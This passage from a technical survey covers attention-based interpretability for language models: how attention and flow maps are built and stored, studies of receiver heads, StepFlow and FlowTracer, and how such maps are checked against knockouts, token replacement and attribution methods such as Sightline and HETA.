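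A graph of every neuron and connection would be unreadable, so VISIT keeps only the highest-scoring edges at each step and removes any node left without edges. Katz and Belinkov say this rests on the hypothesis that "neurons with the strongest activations exert more significant influences on the output". If many weak neurons together produce an effect, the graph won't show it. Edge widths show the scores used to select the edges. In the attention part of the graph, these scores are attention weights, as in Attention Flows.

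The LLM Transparency Tool (2024) draws the graph of information flow routes, whose edges measure contributions. Users can change the threshold and see which routes remain, so they can quickly check whether a striking pattern depends on one particular threshold.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Storing the weights is often harder than drawing them. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads has

36 × 32 × 4,096² ≈ 19 billion

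attention weights for a text of 4,096 tokens. At two bytes each, they take up 39 GB. Leaving out the empty triangle above the diagonal halves this, but doubling the length of the text quadruples it.

Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing the full attention matrix by computing it in small blocks. They multiply each block of weights by the values, add the result to a running total and discard the weights. A tool that needs the full matrix therefore has to run the model in a slower mode.

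Most tools save memory by storing fewer attention weights. A map for a single receiving position needs only one row per head, which in this example comes to 4.7 million weights, or 9 MB. TokenScope records attention as the model generates each token, and users can set which layer to read and how many top sources to keep (ten in Esmaeili and Fard's example). It needs access to the model's weights and probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

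Averaging also saves space. Dong, Li and colleagues (*How Does Reasoning Flow?*, 2026) run the finished text through the model once more and average all heads in the middle third of the layers. If the program adds up the heads as it goes, the final map takes 34 MB instead of 39 GB, but it no longer shows which layer or head made a connection.

### Which sentences later sentences attend to

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In the solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the working averaged 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. Grouping the tokens by sentence reduces one head's matrix from about 18 million entries to about 21,000, and a sentence is often one step of the argument.

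When a model writes a long answer, the vector at one position determines the next token, which the model then reads back in. No mixing matrix records this link, so an attention map can show how later positions used the token but not why the model wrote it.

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 1,920 heads, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. For every head, they averaged the weights between each pair of sentences and then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. In some heads, which they call receiver heads, a few sentences received far more attention than the others. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. Sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received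 the most attention from receiver heads, and calculations received little.

The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads also reached 0.45, so a large part of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Sentence position may explain some of it. An early sentence competes with few others for attention from the sentences just after it, while a late sentence is closer on average to those that can attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects but correct for them only by ignoring pairs of nearby sentences.

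They tested the heads by removing them. The comparison removed the same number of other heads from each layer, with some overlap in the largest test because receiver heads filled most of certain layers:

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 512, more than a quarter of the model's heads, produced a clear gap between the two kinds, which suggests that receiver heads as a group matter more than others. This result does not test the sentence map, because removing a head stops everything it does, including its attention to sentences that are pale on the map.

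Bogdan and colleagues tested the sentences directly with two other interventions. In one, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times from a given point, with and without the original sentence, and measured how the later sentences changed. In the other, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in the model's later predictions. Receiver-head scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the effects from rewriting and 0.19 with those from blocking.

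The scores correlated positively with the effects of rewriting in 18 of 20 solutions, so they contain some information about influence, but the correlation is too weak to identify the influential sentences from the scores alone. The two interventions agreed with each other no better, with a correlation of 0.20 between their sentence-to-sentence effects. Both are noisy, and they measure partly different things, since rewriting also captures indirect effects through the new text.

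In one case from the study, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, and it was heading for the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and it eventually reached the correct answer, 19. Rewriting revealed that this sentence was important, because the share of correct solutions was much higher when the sentence was kept. Interrupting the model at that point and demanding an answer did not reveal this, because the model had not yet finished the calculation.

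*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies receiver-head scores to solutions from a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. It treats high-scoring sentences as the influential ones, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support. A small follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, removed receiver heads on one problem, with 12 rewritten solutions. The measured importance of planning sentences doubled, but it also rose when random heads were removed, and one problem is not enough to draw a conclusion.

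### Solutions that lose touch with earlier steps

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, looked for differences between correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. Their maps use attention times gradient, computed from the loss of each token the model wrote. They averaged the absolute values over heads, rescaled each row to sum to one, and then averaged the resulting scores s between steps:

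M_ij = (1 / (n_i n_j)) Σ_t Σ_k s_tk.

Here t runs over the n_i tokens of the receiving step and k over the n_j tokens of the source step. The question and the final summary count as separate blocks. A left-to-right model predicts token t from position t − 1, so the calculation of s must pair the loss for token t with the attention row at position t − 1. The printed formula uses the row at position t, where the gradient of that loss would be zero.

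In the maps of incorrect solutions, each step in the shallow layers relied mostly on itself and its neighbours and hardly on the question. In the deep layers, the summary relied on itself and the last few steps, and it lost its connection to the earlier reasoning sooner than in correct solutions.

The averaging could explain part of this. If every token in a step of n tokens has half of its row's weight on that step, the step's score for itself is 0.5/n, which is 0.05 for 10 tokens and 0.0125 for 40. If incorrect solutions had shorter steps, those steps would have higher scores for themselves even if the shares were the same.

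Xu, Pan and colleagues then built StepFlow, which changes the model's computation as the model writes. In the lowest quarter of the layers, it sets a minimum, of at most 15%, for the share of attention that each head gives to the question during the reasoning, and to the reasoning during the summary. If a head gives the question 3%, the reasoning 67% and everything else 30%, StepFlow changes these shares to 15%, 55% and 30%. In the top quarter of the layers, it averages the value vectors of the step just finished, multiplies the result by 0.06 and adds it to the residual stream at the start of the next step.

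Accuracy improved for every model tested on every benchmark, but by very different amounts. R1-Distill-32B gained 11.8 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but only 1.9 on the 2024 contest. It averaged 70.6% over the two contests, about the same as a majority vote over eight ordinary solutions (70.2%), while the extra computation was only about a third.

These gains are stronger evidence that the intervention works than that the maps diagnose the problem correctly, because extra attention to the question might help even if the diagnosis were wrong. StepFlow also made the maps of incorrect solutions look healthier, but it changes the attention in the shallow layers directly, so some improvement there was almost inevitable. Xu, Pan and colleagues call the causal link suggestive. A more direct test would be to predict from each map how much StepFlow should help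 that solution.

An experiment with misplaced step boundaries shows how far the gains depend on real steps. These are the accuracies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Step boundaries | R1-Distill-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No StepFlow | 62.1% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| StepFlow, random boundaries | 62.5% | 66.8% | 59.5% |
| StepFlow, detected boundaries | 64.5% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

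Most of the gain disappeared with random boundaries. In GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining gain matched that of the minimum-attention rule alone, which reached 66.7%. That rule needs only the broad division into question, reasoning and summary. The benefit of the addition at the start of each step therefore seems to depend on where the steps begin.

It is less clear whether this addition carries the previous step's content forward, because, as described, it skips the output matrix W_O. Katz and Belinkov found that head outputs in GPT-2 had no visible relation to the words the layer favoured until they applied W_O.

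### Flow towards the answer

Dong and colleagues' FlowTracer method scores tokens by how much flow they pass from the question to the answer. Its graph has one node per token and no separate layers. The edge from token j to a later token i has weight a_ij, the average attention that i gives to j in the middle layers.

The method first works backwards to find how strongly each token is connected to the answer:

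r(j) = Σ_(i>j) a_ij r(i), with r = 1 for answer tokens.

It then replaces each weight by

p_ij = a_ij r(i) / r(j),

which is the share of token j's connection to the answer that passes through token i. The shares leaving a token sum to one, because the numerators add up to r(j). Flow is therefore conserved, and little of it enters a token that the answer hardly uses. Finally, the method divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and sends it forward along these shares.

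In the three-token example, let token 1 be the question and token 3 the answer. The edge weights are 0.6 from token 1 to token 2, 0.5 from token 1 to token 3, and 0.3 from token 2 to token 3. Token 2 has r = 0.3, and token 1 has r = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.68. Of token 1's 0.68, 0.18 (26%) goes through token 2 and 0.5 (74%) goes straight to the answer.

This construction removes one cause of the bias towards early tokens. If there is one question token at the start, one answer token at the end and the same weight c on every edge, each token in between has a flow of c/(1 + c), whatever its position. But real rows must sum to one, so later rows have smaller weights. If every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, the flow through position i is 1/(i + 1), which is about nine times as high at position 10 as at position 100. An attention sink on the first token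 gets no extra flow, because no earlier token can send flow into it.

Dong and colleagues tested the scores by intervention on 500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They cut off Qwen3-4B's solutions at random points, blocked attention to 20% of the earlier tokens and let the model finish:

| Tokens blocked | Final answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
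| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly predicts which tokens the model can do without. The test did not include a comparison with tokens chosen by plain attention, so it does not show that tracing the flow improves on attention alone. Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks, and some of these may be sinks. Removing a sink can ruin a model's output even when the sink carries no information about the text, so the damage does not prove that reasoning passed through these tokens. The first column is also hard to interpret. In 31% of the high-flow cases, the answer changed but was wrong both times, which is a lot for easy problems. Failures to extract the answer may account for some of these cases.

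The main use of FlowTracer is in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and learns from which solutions were correct. The standard method in the study, GRPO, gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame. FlowTracer multiplies this by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow, which adds 2% to 5% to the time of a training step. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, for solutions of up to 1,024 or 8,192 tokens:

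| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1,024 | Qwen3-4B, 8,192 | Qwen3-8B, 1,024 | Qwen3-8B, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 50.3% |
| Random | 37.2% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
| High attention | 38.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| High flow | 39.4% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |

Flow beat plain attention here by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Giving the extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the lowest flow reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at the shorter length from 39.4% to 37.8%. The order of the scores is therefore useful for training, but their sizes were not useful as weights. Weighting each token by its raw flow cut the smaller model's accuracy from 37.1% to 28.7%. Tripling the credit of the top 40% did almost as much harm, so the cause may be unstable training rather than errors in the map.

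Better training results do not show that the map traces the model's reasoning. Giving a token extra credit can help for other reasons, such as the model deciding at that token what to do next. When Dong and colleagues gave extra credit only to high-flow punctuation and other delimiters, the smaller model reached 38.8%, which captured about three quarters of the full gain. Giving the same credit to randomly chosen delimiters would show how much of that gain depends on the flow scores.

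## Checking a map against interventions

Researchers can test a map by changing something in the model or its input and comparing the effect with the map's scores. This is a more direct test than better training results.

### Cutting connections

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. This test for transformers sets the attention weights between two positions to zero in a group of layers. Endy and colleagues adapted it for their knockouts on Mamba.

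The study traced how models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and found three stages, summarised by Hecate He (2023). In the early layers, the last token of the subject ("Music") gathers information about the subject. The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

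Knockouts can provide evidence for the second and third stages by showing at which depth each connection matters. They cannot reveal the first stage, because much of it happens in feed-forward networks, which act within a single position. Endy and colleagues repeated the knockouts on Llama 3 and Mistral and found patterns consistent with GPT-2's. But the stages may not describe every transformer equally well. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward networks are key to storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

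Researchers usually block information flow in several neighbouring layers at once, since information blocked in one layer can often pass through the next. A wider window of layers disrupts the model more and shows less precisely at which depth the information moves. In the smallest models that Endy and colleagues tested, a nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers, and knockouts hurt these models much more than the larger ones.

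The result also depends on how the cut is made. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, sets the score of the chosen pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which then divides the freed weight among the remaining tokens. In the three-token example, cutting token 1 off from position 3 this way changes the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Position 3 loses token 1's contribution but also takes twice as much from the other two tokens, and either change could lower the probability of the answer. Zeroing the weight after the softmax gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2. This avoids the increase, but the weights now sum to 0.5, whereas in training they always summed to one. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead gives every permitted token the same weight, here one third. This keeps the total at one, but it tests the head's whole choice of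 tokens rather than one connection.

*Back to the Question* also uses knockouts to correct errors. It takes questions that a model got wrong because of distracting images, cuts attention to those images, and counts how many answers become correct. A corrected answer is stronger evidence than a spoiled one, because almost any disturbance can spoil an answer but few should correct a wrong one.

A knockout that changes little is weak evidence that the model ignored the source. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), cutting an answer's attention to an image leaves all other connections intact, along with the keys and values that the model computed before the cut. If the words of the question already carry information from the image, the answer can still get it through them. The study also separates the answers that the cut reached from those it did not. When a cut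 begins partway through an answer, a short answer may end before the cut starts, and including such answers in the average makes the connection look less important.

### Replacing and removing tokens

Tests on the input don't require access to the model's layers, but the result depends on what replaces the token. In "the key to the cabinets", changing "key" to "lock" leaves the following verb singular, while changing it to "keys" makes the verb plural. Deleting the word gives "the to the cabinets", which is ungrammatical and may disturb the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to number. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, leave the text unchanged and stop every position from attending to the token being tested. The other tokens keep their places, but the model runs with an attention pattern it would not have produced itself.

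Random replacements are also noisy, so the two sets of effects that Jin and colleagues measured agreed only moderately. Their rough estimate of the highest correlation a map can reach with the average of the two sets is √(2r / (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the sets. This gives 0.86 to 0.91, so a map's score of 0.6 should be compared with a maximum of about 0.9 rather than 1.

Changing the attention weights without changing the tokens, or the reverse, can create a combination that would never occur in normal use. The same objection was raised in the 2019 debate about substitute weights. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such a combination by giving models prompts with corrupted words, then combining the attention pattern from the clean prompt with the token vectors from the corrupted one. The clean pattern made performance significantly worse in three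 of four models, because it directed the heads to positions that now held the wrong content. Restoring both together recovered 45% to 71% of the lost performance in the three models where the effect was significant. The effect of an attention pattern therefore depends on the content it retrieves, and a test that changes only one of them can give a misleading result.

Later layers can also compensate for a change. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of the correct word and a backup head adds 0.5. If the backup head adds 1.8 when the first head is off, the logit falls from 2.5 to 1.8, so the measured effect is only 0.7 for a head that was contributing 2. This is probably why Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on so many heads at once. A model may also compensate for a missing word. If a text calls a city "Paris, the capital of France", blanking "Paris" may change little, because the model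 can infer the name from the rest of the phrase.

### What an attention weight can prove

The theorem of Xu and colleagues that small changes reach later positions only through attention rests on a formula for a single head. It gives the effect of a small change at position j on the head's output o_i at position i:

∂o_i/∂h_j = A_ij W_O [ W_V + (v_j − v̄_i) q_iᵀ W_K / √d ].

Here h_j is the normalised vector at position j, v_j is its value vector, q_i is the query at position i, and v̄_i is the weighted average of values that the head computes at position i. The first term in the brackets comes from the token's value and the second from its key. If the token's value equals the average, the second term is zero, because giving the token more weight doesn't change the average.

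The weight A_ij multiplies both terms, but it does not determine the size of the effect. Take a head of dimension 1 in which the query and all the matrices equal 1. Let three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that a position term in the scores makes their weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 1.7. The sensitivities to the three tokens are

0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15,
0.3 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.39,
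0.2 × (1 + 1.3) = 0.46.

The token with the largest weight has the smallest effect.

A large attention weight doesn't prove that the model uses a token. A head can put almost all its weight on a token and still add nothing from it to the residual stream, if the head's value and output matrices map the token's vector to zero. Therefore, no formula that uses only attention weights can guarantee that a token has a minimum effect.

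A tiny weight does not prove that the token is irrelevant either, because the token's content also sets its key. Suppose a head divides its attention between a token with the score 20u and an attention sink with the score 0, where u depends on the token's content. If u is −1, the token's weight is 1/(1 + e²⁰), or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the head outputs almost exactly the sink's value and the model predicts one word. Changing the token's content so that u is 1 would give the token nearly all the weight and change the model's prediction.

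Xu and colleagues found no such case in their data. They examined 11,746 parts of prompts that Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, had used in its output. Each part received a weight of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads, and the median part from over 1,000. The example rules out a general proof based on small weights, but near-zero weights on something the model uses may be rare in practice.

### When gradients and removal fail

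Gradients can miss a decisive token when the model is confident. If p is the probability of the word the model wrote and J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the token's vector, the gradient of log p has a length of at most

√2 (1 − p) ‖J‖.

As p approaches 1, this limit approaches zero unless the logits become correspondingly more sensitive. Suppose the model chooses between two words with logits 20u and 0, and u is 1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to u is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, even though changing u to −1 would reverse the choice. The difference between the two logits has a slope of 20, which is a good reason to trace logits instead of log-probabilities. Probabilities near 1 are common. Xu and colleagues found that, for one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

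Removing a token avoids this problem when the token determines the output, because the prediction then changes. But like blanking a value vector within a layer, removal fails when the same information occurs twice. If a prompt gives a phone number in two places and the model needs only one, only removing both copies together shows that the model used the number.

### A test on prompts from real programs

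Xu and colleagues then tested how well attention weights predict use in practice. They collected prompts from open-source programs. Each prompt had a fixed template with slots for text such as a question or a document. The real inputs were not available, so a language model wrote plausible text for the slots. The test covered 4,918 slots for each of four models, or 19,672 pairs of slot and output. The programs came from 2,103 groups of related code repositories that were not used to train the method.

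Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each output had used the text in a slot. The judges agreed substantially before discussing their answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The outputs had not used 12% to 14% of the slots.

The method, Sightline, calculates how much attention each slot receives from the positions that predict the output. For every head, it records the average, the peak, and the slot's share of the attention to the prompt, leaving out the first token. This gives 3,456 numbers per slot for Qwen3-8B. Sightline then passes the logarithms of these numbers to a logistic regression classifier.

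The table shows the lowest and highest results across the four models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for used and unused slots, and calling every slot used would score about 47. AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that a used item gets a higher score than an unused one, so 50 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Macro-F1, all prompts | AUROC, duplicated text | AUROC, most confident outputs |
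|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 |
| Replacing the slot's text | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 |
| Removing the slot's text | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 |
| Fisher information | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 |

Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to small changes in the input, so it has the same problem as the gradient when outputs are confident. The results match the theory on both kinds of difficult case. To test duplication, Xu and colleagues added extra copies of a passage that the output repeated, along with an unrelated distractor. Removal distinguished the original passage from the distractor with an AUROC of 92.9–96.6 when there were no extra copies but only 54.0–68.8 when there were two, while Sightline was hardly affected.

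A single replacement can also miss a use. In 84 cases among Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs, the standard replacement left the output unchanged but a different replacement value changed it. Sightline identified 79.8% of these uses, and removal identified 46.4%.

The overall Macro-F1 scores need more caution, because Sightline learned from the same kind of judgement that the test used. Xu and colleagues addressed this by training classifiers on the other methods' scores with the same labels, and all of them still did worse than Sightline. But the judges saw only the prompt and the output. If a document states that Paris is in France and the model repeats it, a judge may reasonably say that the model used the document. The model might have given the same answer without it, in which case removal would score poorly for correctly finding no effect. A separate check planted unique names and numbers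 in the slots, so it did not need judges. Sightline recognised all 476 cases in which the output repeated a planted value, but this check did not measure false alarms.

### Why the heads have to stay separate

Averaging the heads in each layer lowered Sightline's Macro-F1 by 6.6 to 13.7 points. An average can hide heads cancelling each other, as in an example from Xu and colleagues. Head A gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two pieces of text. Head C gives all its weight to the first piece, but the product of its value and output matrices is −0.6 times that of head A. The first piece therefore contributes 0.6 and −0.6 times the same vector, which cancel, so only the second piece affects the output.

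Both heads give more weight to the first piece, with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two pieces. Any score that can only rise with attention will rank the pieces in the wrong order. A classifier can learn to subtract 0.6 times head C's weight from head A's, which gives the correct scores of 0 and 0.4. In the experiment, preventing the classifier from treating any head's attention to a piece as evidence that the piece was not used lowered its AUROC on Qwen3-8B's development data from 96.5 to between 91.4 and 92.2.

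The logarithms seem to matter too. AT2 also gives each head its own coefficient, but it uses the attention weights rather than their logarithms. Trained on the same labels as Sightline, it reached a Macro-F1 of only 75.8 to 81.0. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between weights of 0.001 and 0.01 counts as much as the difference between 0.1 and 1, so the classifier can use small but consistent differences in attention.

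Sightline uses only direct attention from the output to the slot. In Qwen3-8B, this route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a slot's text, and adding routes with one intermediate stop did not improve Macro-F1. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the best route usually has a single jump.

### What the calibrated error rate promises

Sightline can also set its threshold to keep the rate of missed uses at or below a chosen level α. From each of n groups of programs, Xu and colleagues take one slot that the output used, then sort the slots' scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 groups and α = 1%, it is the tenth-lowest score. If a new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold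 is at most 1%.

The guarantee applies to the average over many programs and possible calibration sets, not to each individual prompt or type of output. When Xu and colleagues set Qwen3-8B's threshold to miss 5% of uses overall, Sightline missed 10.1% of the uses in the most confident fifth of outputs. Calibrating each fifth separately corrected this. The guarantee also depends on new programs resembling the old ones, although the miss rate stayed near 1% when they calibrated on a different collection. Because the judges' labels define what counts as a use, the guarantee does not cover uses that the judges did not label.

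The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. A method with a random score can satisfy it by marking nearly every slot as used. A better score lets the method rule out more unused slots at the same miss rate. With α at 1%, Sightline correctly ruled out 43.9% to 65.6% of unused slots, compared with 22.4% to 37.7% for the best alternative on each model. It still marked the other 34.4% to 56.1% as used.

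### Why studies report different agreement

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, found much better agreement between rollout and interventions than Jin and colleagues did. Their own method, HETA, gives token i the score

M_i (β S_i + γ K_i).

M_i is a version of rollout that accounts for the length of the value vectors. S_i measures curvature, which is how the slope of the output changes as the token's vector changes. K_i measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change when the method masks the token. The coefficients β and γ are both 0.5.

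To test the scores, they replaced what selected tokens contributed to the predicting position with the corresponding values from a reference run, which is called activation patching. They then correlated each method's ranking with the change in the log-probability of the correct word:

| Score | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA without M | 0.53 | 0.51 |
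| Rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.41 | 0.40 |

HETA has an advantage in this comparison because K_i is computed by intervening on each token, while rollout predicts the effects from attention weights alone. Causal tracing also ranks tokens by intervening, but its correlation was only about 0.6, so two kinds of intervention can produce considerably different rankings.

The paper's results for agreement with marked evidence are also hard to interpret. The measure subtracts the share of the score on irrelevant text from the share on relevant words. The shares sum to 1, so the result cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA.

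Lan and colleagues tested a simpler score. For each layer, their method takes the largest weight that any head gives an input token from the position predicting the next word. It multiplies this weight by 0.8, adds 0.2, and multiplies the results across all layers. The added 0.2 stops one layer without attention from reducing the score to zero. A token scores high if some head attends to it strongly in layer after layer.

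They used Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The first column of results shows how well each method ranked the answer words above the rest of the paragraph, where 1 is perfect. The second compares masking the least important tokens with masking the most important ones. It is higher if the first leaves the model's response largely intact and the second changes it:

| Score | Finding the answer words | Effect of masking |
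|---|---|---|
| Attention consistency | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |

AtMan changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output, but it did poorly on the masking test. So a method based on interventions doesn't necessarily predict the effects of other interventions well. The scores in the first column are optimistic because Lan and colleagues calculated them at every step of the response and kept the best one for each question, which requires already knowing the answer. The masking test used an average over the steps instead, and attention consistency and AttnLRP were practically tied on it.

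Rollout's correlation with interventions was nearly 0.5 in one study but at most 0.32 on any task in Jin and colleagues' tests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the position of the relevant words explains the difference. Rollout favours early tokens, so it does better when the important words come early, but in their prompts these words could be anywhere. One of Pramanik and colleagues' datasets inserts distracting sentences between two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The word that helps the model predict "Tokyo" then comes before the distractors, so rollout's bias towards early tokens would tend to raise its correlation.

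The studies also differ in whether and how they intervene. Jin and colleagues replaced words in the input, so every later layer could respond to the change, including by attending to different tokens. Pramanik and colleagues patched contributions to the predicting position, which is closer to what an attention map describes. Lan and colleagues' first measure involves no intervention, and it gives no credit for finding a word in the question that directed the model's attention.
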